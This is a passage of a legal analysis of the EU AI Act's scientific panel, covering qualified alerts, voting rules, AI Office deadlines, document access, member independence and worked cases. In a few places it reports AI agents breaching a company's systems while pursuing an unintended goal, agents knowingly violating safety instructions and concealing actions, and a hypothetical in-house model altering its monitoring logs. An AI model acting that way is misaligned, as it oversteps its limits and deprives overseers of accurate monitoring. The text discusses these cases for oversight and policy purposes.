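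The panel's rules of procedure could reverse this effect. Article 8 requires them to cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which the chair circulates a proposal and the members adopt it unless they object by a deadline. Suppose 12 members support an alert, five object and 43 do not reply. The alert would fall 19 votes short in an ordinary vote, but it could pass in a silence procedure if the rules counted silence as consent and did not let five objections block it. The rules may also add "more specific procedures" for alerts, and the words "at least" before "a simple majority" might allow a higher threshold.

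Article 8 also requires the rules to be published, but the Commission's web page about the panel, as updated on 5 November 2026, did not mention them. It is therefore not publicly clear whether the panel has adopted rules, or whether silence can count as consent to an alert. The panel can adopt rules only if the Secretariat proposes and agrees to them, so the AI Office has some influence over how easily the panel can send it an alert.

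### The AI Office's two weeks

The panel submits the alert through a secure interface, which must also allow alerts to be corrected, modified or withdrawn. The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and decide whether to take any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93, such as requesting information, evaluating the model or requesting changes to it. If it decides against all of them, it must close the alert.

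Article 19 gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a "complete" alert to process it. Until it decides, the AI Office can request more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. A request therefore appears to restart the two weeks, not just pause them. The panel regulation does not limit the number of requests, so the AI Office could delay a decision by making repeated ones. The regulation also attaches no consequence to a missed deadline.

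The AI Office may put its questions to "the requesting member of the scientific panel", which is an odd phrase because a majority of the panel adopts the alert. Article 16 uses nearly the same words for the panel's requests for provider documents, which one member submits on behalf of others, so the drafters probably copied the phrase from there. In practice, the AI Office would presumably question whoever prepared the alert.

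The Commission's most likely first response to a credible alert is a request for information under Article 91, because two weeks is enough time to decide what to ask the provider but not to find out whether the model is dangerous.

The AI Office must inform the AI Board before it takes a measure, but the Board cannot veto the measure. Once the AI Office has decided to act, the Secretariat consults the panel's Chair and appoints a rapporteur (a lead expert) and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. These experts need not be the ones who raised the alert.

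The AI Office has much less to do if it closes an alert. Article 19 of the panel regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons or inform the Board, even though at least 31 experts have approved the alert. By contrast, if the AI Office refuses the panel's request for provider documents, it must give reasons, even if only one expert would receive them. It must also report regularly to the Board on such requests.

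### What an alert changes in law

The Commission does not have to act on an alert, because Article 90(2) provides only that it "may" use its powers to assess the matter. Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital cannot turn an option in an article into a duty. Article 19 also expressly provides for alerts that lead to no measures. Neither the Act nor the panel regulation gives the panel a right of appeal.

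*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate models and request measures. The Commission can also do all of these things without an alert. The main legal difference between an alert and a downstream provider's complaint is that the AI Office must evaluate the alert and reach a decision, whereas it can leave the complaint unanswered.

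An alert also makes two of the Commission's powers easier to justify. Article 92(1)(b) mentions alerts under the risk ground in particular as a reason to evaluate a systemic-risk model, and Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) mention alerts as an occasion for designating a model as one with systemic risk. If the provider later challenged the Commission in court, the Commission could point to the reasoned suspicion of a majority of its independent experts.

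As adopted in 2024, Article 52(4) refers to alerts under Article 90(1)(a), the risk ground, even though Article 90(1)(b), the classification ground, covers whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Article 51(1)(b) refers to alerts without distinguishing between the grounds. The discrepancy probably makes no practical difference, because Article 52(4) also lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative. But a careful panel would invoke both grounds where the evidence allowed it.

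Article 19 of the panel regulation lets the AI Office either take measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act or close the alert. It is less obvious how designation fits in, since it falls under Article 52. If the AI Office immediately agreed with the panel and wanted only to designate the model, it would apparently have to close the alert.

Closing the alert would not prevent the designation, because the Commission's power to designate comes from the Act and an implementing regulation cannot remove it. The two texts are also consistent if the Commission proceeds in stages. Article 90(2) lets it use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". It can therefore first ask the provider for information under Article 91, which keeps the alert open, and then designate the model under Article 52 on the basis of the answers. This order is also fairer to the provider, who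 can correct the panel's facts before the Commission decides.

### A model below the compute threshold

Suppose a laboratory in Montreal sells a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), trained on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text or other data). A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24 operations.

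That is 42% of the 10^25 threshold, so the Act does not presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the laboratory has not notified the Commission. But several biologists on the panel have found that the model is unusually good at planning experiments with viruses, and they want the Commission to designate it.

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for such a designation but does not weight them or require a model to meet all of them.

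| Annex XIII criterion | The laboratory's model | Effect on the case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 70 billion | Weakens it, because many leading models are larger |
| Quality or size of the data set | 10 trillion tokens | Little either way |
| Computation used for training | 4.2 × 10^24 operations | Weakens it |
| Types of input and output | Text and biological sequences | Strengthens it, because the annex gives biological sequences as an example |
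| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Equals the best models at planning virus experiments, is mediocre at most other tasks, and can operate laboratory software | Strengthens it, but only in one field |
| Reach in the internal market | 14,000 registered business users in the EU | Strengthens it, because the annex presumes a high impact from 10,000 |
| Number of registered end-users | 300,000 | Adds a little |

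The laboratory has only a limited defence in arguing that its model is well below the threshold. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, but it does not presume that a model below it lacks them. Article 51(1)(b) would have little purpose if the threshold settled the question.

The laboratory's better defence is that its model is mediocre at most tasks. It could argue that excelling in one field does not make the model equivalent to the most advanced models, which are the standard for comparison. The panel could reply that Article 51(1)(b) refers to equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact, and cite the 14,000 business users as evidence of impact. But a model can be popular without being dangerous, and most of those users may only be summarising laboratory notes. The strongest alert would combine capability and impact by arguing that the model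 gives a very large number of organisations an ability that, until now, only systemic-risk models have offered.

Suppose 34 members vote for the alert, nine vote against and 17 do not vote. The alert passes, and the panel submits it on 3 March. The AI Office has until 17 March, but on 12 March it asks for the results of the virus tests. The panel supplies them on 24 March, which moves the deadline to 7 April. On 2 April, the AI Office informs the Board, and the Commission then sends the laboratory a request for information about its training run and customers.

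If the answers confirm the panel's figures, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(4). The laboratory would then have the same duties as other providers of systemic-risk models. If the answers show that only 6,000 of the business users are in the EU, the presumption about reach no longer applies. The panel's case would then rest mainly on the virus tests, and the Commission might reasonably decline to designate the model.

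In this example, the Montreal laboratory has broken no rule by not giving notice, because the duty to notify applies to models with high-impact capabilities and the laboratory can reasonably think that its model has none. An alert is useful because the laboratory would probably never have raised the matter in its own reports.

### The 2024 dispute over the voting threshold

The Commission consulted the public on a draft of the panel regulation from 18 October to 15 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy. The draft required a qualified majority of the members for an alert, which is more than a simple majority. If the threshold were two-thirds, which is common, an alert would need 40 out of 60 votes.

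The Commission justifies the high voting threshold in recital 10 of the final regulation by citing the "possible implications of a qualified alert for a provider". A provider may have to answer detailed questions, give evaluators access to its model and, if the Commission designates the model, take on all the duties in Article 55. A high threshold also protects the panel's credibility. If the panel sent alerts that most of its members doubted, the AI Office would soon take less notice of them, and each one would still take up the time of a small staff.

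The Future of Life Institute called the draft's qualified majority requirement "an unnecessarily high bar". It noted that an alert does not automatically lead to designation, and warned that the requirement could cause deadlock and delay while models developed quickly. It asked for a simple majority, which the Commission adopted.

The Institute had the better argument, because the AI Office already protects providers from weak alerts, which it can close within two weeks without contacting the provider. An unwarranted alert takes up some of the AI Office's working time, but if the panel wrongly withholds an alert, the AI Office may not hear of the danger until the harm has occurred.

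The same reasoning raises doubts about the simple majority. The panel's expertise ranges from cybersecurity and biology to the measurement of computing power, so perhaps ten members could judge an alert about viruses. To reach 31 votes, those ten would have to persuade at least 21 colleagues in other fields, some of whom might prefer not to vote on a subject they do not know well. Unless the rules of procedure count silence as consent, their missing votes would count against the alert. By comparison, a request for a provider's documents needs the support of only a third of the members. A similar threshold for alerts, with the number of votes stated, would have let the AI Office decide how much weight to give a minority's concern.

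A minority can still raise a concern with the AI Office informally, for example in a meeting, and the Commission can investigate on its own initiative. The panel has already had some influence informally. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that the panel contributed questions to information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions no qualified alert. But an informal warning does not start the two-week period, and the AI Office does not have to reach a decision on it.

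The consultation also drew objections to the AI Office's freedom to ignore the panel. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) noted that the draft gave the AI Office no deadline for dealing with the panel's requests and did not require it to publish its decisions. The final regulation sets a two-week deadline for both those requests and alerts, but does not require the AI Office to publish its decisions.

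### Whether the public learns of an alert

Article 12 of the panel regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations" on tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act, unless this would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests. Article 12 does not mention alerts, but they could arguably count as opinions, since Article 68(3) lists alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks and Article 12 begins with a general requirement that the panel work transparently.

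The drafting history suggests otherwise. A passage of the draft quoted by the European actuaries' association, AAE (2024), listed "recommendations, opinions, or qualified alerts" as separate items. The Future of Life Institute proposed requiring the Secretariat to publish alerts too, without details that would identify the model or its provider, and asked for a public summary of the AI Office's decision on each alert. The final regulation includes neither proposal. Article 12 therefore probably does not require publication, although nothing in it forbids the Commission from publishing an alert voluntarily.

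There are good reasons to keep some alerts secret, at least for a time. An alert that explains how to make a model design a pathogen would help people who want to do harm, and news of an unfounded alert could drive away a provider's customers. But delaying publication, removing dangerous instructions and, as the Institute proposes, removing identifying details would prevent much of this harm. Complete secrecy also weakens the main pressure on the AI Office, because an official who wrongly closes an alert has little to fear if nobody outside the AI Office and the panel knows the alert existed.

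The panel may have another way to make its concerns public. AAE considered the process for alerts well defined, but asked whether the panel could issue opinions and recommendations without review by the AI Office. The final regulation partly addresses this by letting members take on tasks other than alerts on their own initiative. The panel could therefore send a confidential alert about one model and also prepare an opinion on the same danger in models generally. The Secretariat would have to publish the opinion unless an exception applied. But individual members may not disclose confidential information from their work on the panel, and the Commission can dismiss them if they do.

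## What evidence the panel can obtain and how independent it is

An alert must give facts and reasons, but the panel has no investigators of its own and cannot order a provider to hand anything over. Its members can ask the Commission to obtain documents for them, or they can use what people outside the provider can find out.

### Documents from the provider

Under Article 91(3) of the Act, the panel can ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information. The Commission may agree if the panel needs the information for its tasks and the request is proportionate. (In the version that the European Commission publishes, the paragraph places those tasks in Article 68(2), which actually deals with the experts' qualifications. The panel regulation correctly cites Article 68(3).)

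Articles 15 to 17 of the panel regulation set out the procedure:

1. The Secretariat appoints a member as rapporteur for a task. Only a rapporteur can request documents.
2. At least a third of the members, which means 20 of the 60, authorise the rapporteur to make the request.
3. The rapporteur explains the purpose of the request and names the contributors who will work on it. The request must show that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from carrying out the task, and that it covers no more material than the task needs.
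4. The AI Office assesses the request within two weeks of receiving it in complete form, taking trade secrets into account. As with an alert, it can delay its decision by asking for more information.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send the provider a request. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
6. Before seeing the answer, the rapporteur promises in writing to use it only for the stated purpose and describes how the material will stay confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. Otherwise, the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read the material for a limited time.

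The requirement to show that a refusal would prevent the task fits alerts poorly, because an alert needs only a reason to suspect a problem. Members who already have such a reason can send the alert without the documents, so the AI Office may reply that a refusal prevents nothing. Members with very little evidence will struggle to explain which documents they need. The biologists studying the Montreal laboratory's model are somewhere in between. They may know from their own tests what the model can do, but not how many of its business customers are in the EU. A request for that figure has a fair chance of succeeding, though a request for all the laboratory's training records probably does not.

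Normally only three members will see what the provider sends, although an alert needs 31 votes. The regulation does not specify how much the three may tell their colleagues. A summary seems permissible if the stated purpose of the request was to prepare an alert, but a careful rapporteur would check with the AI Office before circulating one. Without a summary, most members would have to trust the three members' judgment when they vote.

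The AI Office also receives the documents before the panel does, so an alert based only on them would give the Office no new facts. The alert could still be useful, because a specialist may notice that a reassuring result came from a badly designed test.

### Alerts that members start themselves

Members can decide to prepare an alert at any time, but it is doubtful whether they can then request documents. Article 15(2) reserves such requests for a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat, and members acting on their own initiative do not have one.

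Panel members can probably get a rapporteur for an alert if the AI Office is willing. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* lists alerting the AI Office to systemic risks among the panel's tasks, and the panel regulation lets the Commission appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also mentions rapporteurs for qualified alerts. But the Commission has no duty to appoint one. Members who thought the AI Office had overlooked a danger would need its cooperation to get a rapporteur, have their request for information approved and read the answer.

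### Trade secrets

A provider could reasonably defend these restrictions. Its documents may describe how it trained the model, how it tests for dangerous abilities and where its defences are weak. Panel members have other jobs, serve two-year terms and may later work for a competitor. Secrecy rules can stop members from passing on a document, but members would still remember the testing methods they had read about.

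To protect such information, Article 13 of the panel regulation requires members to sign a declaration of confidentiality and follow the Commission's security rules. They must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which binds them to professional secrecy even after their duties end. Dismissal from the panel would be a mild penalty for leaking a valuable secret, although Article 13 allows the Commission to take "all appropriate measures".

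The provider's concerns are a good reason not to send its documents to all 60 members. They are a weaker reason to keep three experts from reading the documents, because Article 92 already lets the Commission appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model with access to its source code. The concerns also don't apply to an alert based on public evidence.

### Evidence from outside the company

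Article 90(3) allows an alert to include information that the panel has gathered on its own initiative. The panel can gather this most directly by testing the model through the access that the provider sells to the public.

Suppose the biologists write 150 problems about planning virus experiments, none of which has appeared online. They give the problems to the Montreal model, to one of the best systemic-risk models and to an older, ordinary model. Two virologists mark each answer without knowing which model wrote it. The Montreal model solves 96 problems (64%), the systemic-risk model 99 (66%) and the older model 45 (30%).

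The margin of error for the Montreal model, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 150) ≈ 0.077, or about 8 percentage points.

The test therefore cannot show which of the two stronger models is better, but the gap between them and the older model is far too large to be due to chance. These results would give the panel reason to suspect that the Montreal model matches the best models in this field.

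When a model declines to answer a test question, an outsider often cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or a safety filter blocked the answer. The provider may also change the model between the test and the alert, so members should record dates and version names. Members can learn little from public access about how much computation went into training, and nothing about a more capable model that the provider keeps for its own use.

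Public databases of AI incidents can help show that a problem recurs across products. But an alert has to identify a model, and these databases rely heavily on press reports, which often name the product but not the model inside it.

Hearings could fill some of these gaps. The panel cannot compel anyone to attend, but a downstream provider might be glad to explain how a model fails in its product. Such testimony would be useful because the panel regulation does not give members automatic access to the complaints and incident reports that reach the AI Office. A hearing is less suitable for an employee who fears losing their job, since the Commission must publish who took part.

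The panel's power to hold hearings is also limited, because the Chair may decline even if three members ask for one. The terms of the 2025 call further require the Secretariat's agreement, but a recruitment notice cannot override the regulation.

Members can also draw on published research and expert assessments. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September 2026 assessment by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, could have supported an alert. That panel is a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly and is separate from the EU's scientific panel. The assessment examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. It concluded that three long-feared risk factors had occurred together: the agents pursued a goal nobody had intended,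 they were capable enough to act on it, and their surroundings did not stop them.

The incident is good evidence of a concrete risk because the agents affected a real company's systems. The UN panel also found that current training methods can lead agents to violate safety instructions knowingly and conceal their actions. But its brief would not have been enough for an alert by itself, for several reasons:

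- Its wider findings concern AI agents and training methods in general, whereas an alert concerns a particular model.
- The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in development before their release, so members would have had to show that the agents ran on a model that the Act covers.
- OpenAI could have blamed the conditions of the test. The UN panel's own "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.
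- One incident does not show how often a model would behave in the same way.

Members could have dealt with the last point by running repeated trials in a sealed environment, if they had access to the model. The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, using questions the panel had contributed.

### Time and money

Preparing good evidence takes a lot of work. In the virus test, three models each answer 150 problems, producing 450 answers. If two virologists each mark every answer and spend ten minutes on each one, they need 150 hours in total, or about four working weeks of one person's time. Writing the problems would take even longer.

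Under Article 9 of the panel regulation, members receive no pay for alerts they start themselves, and the regulation provides no budget for tests. In practice, the members most able to prepare an alert will be those whose employers already test models and let them use the results or equipment. Some of those employers may earn money from the laboratories.

The AI Office is not well placed to do the testing for the panel. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

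Obtaining provider documents adds further delay. Suppose the AI Office takes two weeks to approve a request, the provider takes four weeks to answer, and arranging access takes another week. The members then need three weeks to write the alert and vote on it, and the AI Office needs two weeks to decide how to respond. The process would take 12 weeks, and by then the provider may have released a newer model. When a danger is urgent, members would do better to send an alert based on public evidence and leave the documents to the AI Office. If the AI Office then decides to evaluate the model, it can appoint panel members to help, with far better access than they had when they wrote the alert.

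### The members

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026. According to the Commission, most of the 60 members work in academia, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

The panel regulation limits each country in the EU and the European Economic Area to three members, and gives each at least one if a suitable candidate applies and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, criticised the national quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission had chosen anyone. He doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced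 models, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions and look for people with direct experience of testing models outside the leading companies.

The Commission's list of members shows that it met the quotas and also appointed specialists from elsewhere. Of the 60 members, 49 are from the EU, Iceland or Norway, only one more than the minimum. Each of the 27 member states has at least one national on the panel, and Iceland and Norway have one each. Of the other 11 members, one is from Switzerland and ten are from countries such as Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. The list does not show how many members have tested an advanced model themselves.

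### Ties to the laboratories

Article 10 of the panel regulation requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. During their term, they may not be employees of a provider or have a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The 2025 call left out that qualification and excluded anyone with a contract with a provider. Taken literally, this would exclude a professor who pays for a chatbot subscription. The regulation's wording is more sensible, but someone has to judge which contracts could affect a member's independence, impartiality and objectivity.

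The ban covers only current ties. An expert could have left a laboratory in August 2025 and applied to join the panel in September. The regulation also sets no waiting period before a former member can take a job with a provider.

Members must disclose past ties in their declaration of interests. The form covers employment, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal work in the field over the previous five years. It also covers seats on decision-making bodies, research support, and opinions given in legal or regulatory proceedings. Applicants must declare current investments above €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field, and smaller ones that carry at least 5% of the votes. They must also declare relevant patents and the interests of their spouse, children and parents. Members must update the form when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations but asks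 search engines not to list them.

The Commission's departments decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant, exclude the member from certain work, or require the member to abstain from a discussion or vote.

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to the Commission, called for a stricter approach to conflicts of interest. It argued that AI companies had spent heavily on think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that such conflicts "cannot be managed" and must be eliminated. The letter suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Act's advisory forum instead. It also warned that providers could get decisions overturned in court if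 the panel was not objectively impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024. An alert is not binding, so a provider would probably have to challenge a later decision, such as its model's designation as a systemic-risk model.

Zenner took a more relaxed view. He observed that the best people in the field often have ties to industry, such as research grants or contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He thought this acceptable if enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

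People who work for organisations that test models on behalf of laboratories are the hardest case for independence. They may understand the newest models better than anyone else outside the companies. But their employer may depend on a laboratory for income or early access to models, and could lose either if one of its staff led an alert against that laboratory. A member might also be harder on a client's competitor. A member who learned of a danger through confidential work for a laboratory may not be free to put it in an alert.

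Article 10 does not clearly cover this situation, because the contract is between the laboratory and the member's employer. The declaration covers it only in part. Members must name their employer and disclose support that their research organisation has received, including non-monetary support, which could include free access to models. Payment for a completed test less clearly counts as "support". The form also covers anything else that could appear to undermine the member's independence, but members must rely more on their own judgement about what to disclose under that heading.

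The AI Office is developing a more exact standard for outside evaluators, who test systemic-risk models as part of the provider's risk assessment. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes a proposal to score them on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The proposal does not apply to the panel, but the Commission could reasonably ask the same questions about a panel member's employer.

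Excluding all such experts, as ICCL's approach would seem to require, would deprive the panel of much of the practical knowledge that an alert needs. It seems better to let them explain the evidence but not vote on alerts about their employer's clients or the clients' close competitors. But if the Commission barred ten members from voting and the rules still counted the majority from all 60, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. The panel's rules of procedure could avoid this by leaving barred members out of the count, if the regulation's reference to a majority of "the members" allows it.

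### Ties to the AI Office

Members also need some independence from the AI Office, since an alert may imply that the Office has missed something. Article 68(4) of the Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone. But the Commission selects them, decides which of their work to pay for, judges their conflicts of interest and can renew their terms after two years. A member who hopes for another term has some reason not to embarrass the AI Office. This pressure is probably modest for a professor with a permanent post and greater for a researcher whose organisation wants the AI Office to accept it as an evaluator.

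## Which cases each route can catch when the provider does not report

A provider may fail to report a problem because it does not know about it, is slow, or has decided that the law does not require a report. Complaints and alerts help much more with some of these failures than with others. Unless stated otherwise, the laboratory in the examples below sells a systemic-risk model and has signed the Code of Practice.

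### Harm that the provider has not noticed

Suppose the Ghent company's program starts writing milligrams where doctors dictated micrograms, which multiplies the dose by a thousand. Two patients in different hospitals die. The hospitals tell the Ghent company, but nobody tells the laboratory, so the Code's ten-day deadline for reporting a death does not start.

A laboratory that did not hear of a serious incident has not necessarily broken the Act. Article 55 requires it to keep track of serious incidents, which implies making some effort to hear of them, but not hearing of every one. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's chapter on systemic-risk models, sets out this effort more specifically. It requires signatories to review sources such as media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell downstream providers about any direct channels for reporting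 incidents. A complaint would therefore have to show that the laboratory did not look for incidents, for example by showing that it ignored newspaper articles that named its model.

Writing to the laboratory would be quicker for the Ghent company, because the ten days start once the laboratory knows. But the company may prefer to keep quiet about a fatal fault in its own product. The hospitals and families have less reason to keep quiet, but they cannot use the complaint channel. They can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers against the laboratory if the authority needs this for its own work. The Future of Life Institute thinks combining such a complaint with a request to the Commission could be powerful. It also suggests that people might be able to complain to a national authority about the model itself, but accepts that this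 reading is unconfirmed.

The panel would probably not send an alert about two deaths, since the risk has to exist at Union level. It would have a better case for an alert if members found the same error in several companies' products across several countries. However the AI Office heard of the deaths, it could ask the laboratory how it tracks incidents and whether it knows of others.

### A late report

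Suppose the Ghent company emails the laboratory on 1 June about a death, and the laboratory reports it to the AI Office on 20 July. The report was due by 11 June, so it is 39 days late.

The AI Office may not be able to tell from an incident report whether it was filed late. The Code requires the report to give the dates of the incident, but not the date the signatory learned of its model's involvement, which is when the deadline starts to run. The Ghent company's email supplies that date. If the company attaches it to a complaint, the AI Office can compare it with the report on file and ask the laboratory to explain the delay. If the delay was intentional or negligent, the Commission can fine the laboratory.

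A laboratory that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline, so the complainant would have to argue that 49 days was an "undue delay", which should not be difficult after a death.

The panel cannot send an alert about a late report, because lateness is neither a risk nor a sign of high capabilities. The Commission has promised signatories of the Code "increased trust" and will focus on whether they follow it. The Future of Life Institute infers that information from others may therefore prove important, so complaints may matter particularly for signatories.

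### An event that the provider does not count

A company in Aarhus sells a maintenance agent built on the laboratory's model. The agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, deletes the control settings of a regional water company, and engineers need nine hours to restore the supply by hand. The laboratory hears about the disruption the next day, decides it was serious but not irreversible, and so does not report it.

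Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies currently decide what, when and how to report after AI escapes control. The laboratory has a reasonable argument about irreversibility. To win, the Aarhus company would need another part of the definition, such as serious harm to property if the pumps were damaged. If the laboratory blamed the water company's poor backups, the Aarhus company could also rely on the words "directly or indirectly" in Article 3(49). A recital reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* refers only to incidents "leading to" the listed harms, but a recital cannot narrow the article. The complaint could still fail on a point of law, even if the facts were alarming.

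To issue an alert, the panel would have to show that the model could do the same thing at other plants, on a scale that amounts to a risk at Union level. Alerts do not depend on the definition of a serious incident, so it would not matter whether nine hours counts as irreversible.

This makes alerts particularly useful for what the Code calls a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories need to report near misses only as background to a serious incident that did happen. Herbosch (2026), a member of the panel, raises a similar concern in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

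After a complaint, the AI Office could ask for the laboratory's logs and its reasons for not reporting. After an alert, it could also evaluate the model without first deciding whether the laboratory was wrong.

### A model that the provider has not notified

A developer in Singapore publishes a model's weights under an open-source licence and has not notified the Commission. Anyone who downloads the weights can count 200 billion parameters, and the developer's technical report gives 15 trillion training tokens. The usual rule of thumb puts the training computation at:

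6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

That estimate is 80% above the threshold of 10^25. It would be too high if the model used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, but the panel needs only a reason to suspect that the model qualifies. The case for an alert on the classification ground is therefore strong. If the developer had kept the weights and the token count secret, panel members would have to rely mainly on benchmark results.

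The Commission's complaint form does not cover the duty to notify, but a downstream provider may be able to raise the question of systemic risk indirectly. A company that asked the Singapore developer for documentation and received none could complain under Article 53. The AI Office would then have to consider whether the open-source exemption applies, which depends on whether the model poses systemic risk.

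The AI Office would next ask the developer for its training figures. It could also act on an ordinary letter. Article 52(1), as the European Commission publishes it, lets the Commission designate an unnotified model if it "becomes aware" that the model presents systemic risks, and does not restrict how the Commission becomes aware.

### A dangerous capability without a breach

A company in Porto uses the laboratory's model in a program that finds security flaws in software. During testing, the company's staff find that the model can combine four minor flaws in a hospital records system into an attack that locks every record. Hospitals in 11 member states use the system. Nobody has carried out the attack. The laboratory has tested its model properly, but no one there thought of this combination.

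The Porto company has no obvious infringement to complain about, only a weak argument that the documentation failed to give a good understanding of the model's capabilities.

The case suits an alert on the risk ground because the model, the danger and the countries affected are clear. The panel should show that the attack works repeatedly, and ideally that older models cannot carry it out. Otherwise, the laboratory could reply that its model adds little to the existing danger.

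Independent evaluators might find the same capability. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* generally requires signatories to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators cannot complain unless they are also downstream providers, but the panel can use what they publish.

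After an alert, the AI Office could evaluate the model without alleging a breach. Its power to request information is slightly less certain. Article 91, in the text published by the European Commission, covers only the required documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance, so the laboratory might object to wider questions about a risk that involves no breach. That objection would probably fail, because Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its powers to assess the matter raised in an alert.

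Under Article 93, the European Commission can request mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article attaches no such condition to a request to restrict or withdraw the model. The harsher measure is therefore formally easier to request, although the Commission would still have to show that it was necessary and appropriate. Interim measures would not be available without an infringement.

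### A model that the company keeps for itself

Finally, suppose the laboratory trains a stronger model and uses it only in-house, to write code and run experiments. Staff find that the model has been altering the logs they use to monitor it. Outsiders are unlikely to hear of this unless a contractor talks or the model causes damage outside the laboratory.

A complaint is not possible because no downstream provider has the model, and the European Commission limits the complaint channel to providers that have placed the models concerned on the EU market.

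An alert is possible only if the Act covers the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act (2025)* argues that the Act does not cover an unreleased model unless the company has built it into an internal system and put that system into service. The laboratory's coding and research tools might well count as such a system, and the Commission considers that the exception for internal use does not cover the most capable models. But Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases. The panel would have to show that the Act applies and also find evidence that only insiders have.

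An employee can use the whistleblower tool to send the evidence to the AI Office, but not to the panel. The Office could then question the laboratory without waiting for an alert from the panel.

Self-reporting is also weak here. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, but a laboratory that keeps the model for itself never reaches that deadline. If the laboratory later sells the model, the report must describe how the laboratory has used it, including in developing other models, but by then the internal use may have gone on for months.

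### The cases compared

| What goes wrong | Who outside could know | Complaint | Alert | What the AI Office could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider has not noticed harm in another company's product | The downstream provider, hospitals, families | Only if the provider made too little effort to track incidents | Only if the fault is widespread | Ask how the provider tracks incidents |
| The provider reports late | Whoever told the provider | Yes, with proof of the date | No | Compare the dates, ask for an explanation, consider a fine |
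| The provider decides that an event is not a serious incident | The downstream provider, the victim | Yes, if the event meets the legal definition | Yes, if a repeat would be a risk at Union level | Ask for logs and reasons, or evaluate the model |
| The provider has not notified a systemic-risk model | Anyone who can estimate the computation or measure the capabilities | Only indirectly, for example about missing documentation | Yes, on the classification ground | Ask for training figures, designate the model |
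| A dangerous capability exists without a breach | Downstream providers, evaluators, researchers | Probably not | Yes, on the risk ground | Evaluate the model, then request mitigation |
| The provider uses the model only internally | Contractors, victims if the model causes damage outside | No | Doubtful | Question the provider, if the Act applies |

### A company that sees a risk but no breach

A downstream provider's complaint must concern a breach of the Act, so the Porto company has no suitable procedure for reporting its strong evidence of a risk. The scientific panel can issue an alert on the ground of risk, but it may never learn of the evidence because the Act gives companies no formal way to refer a matter to it.

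The closest equivalent is a hearing under the European Commission's panel regulation, but the company cannot demand one. A hearing would also be a poor place to describe a working attack, because its conclusions are published.

The company could instead write to a panel member, as the European Commission publishes the members' names. The panel regulation does not prohibit members from reading unsolicited evidence and using it in an alert. But the member has no duty to reply, and the company's contract with the laboratory may restrict what it can share. The company could also send the evidence to the AI Office in an ordinary letter, but the Office would have no duty to reply either.

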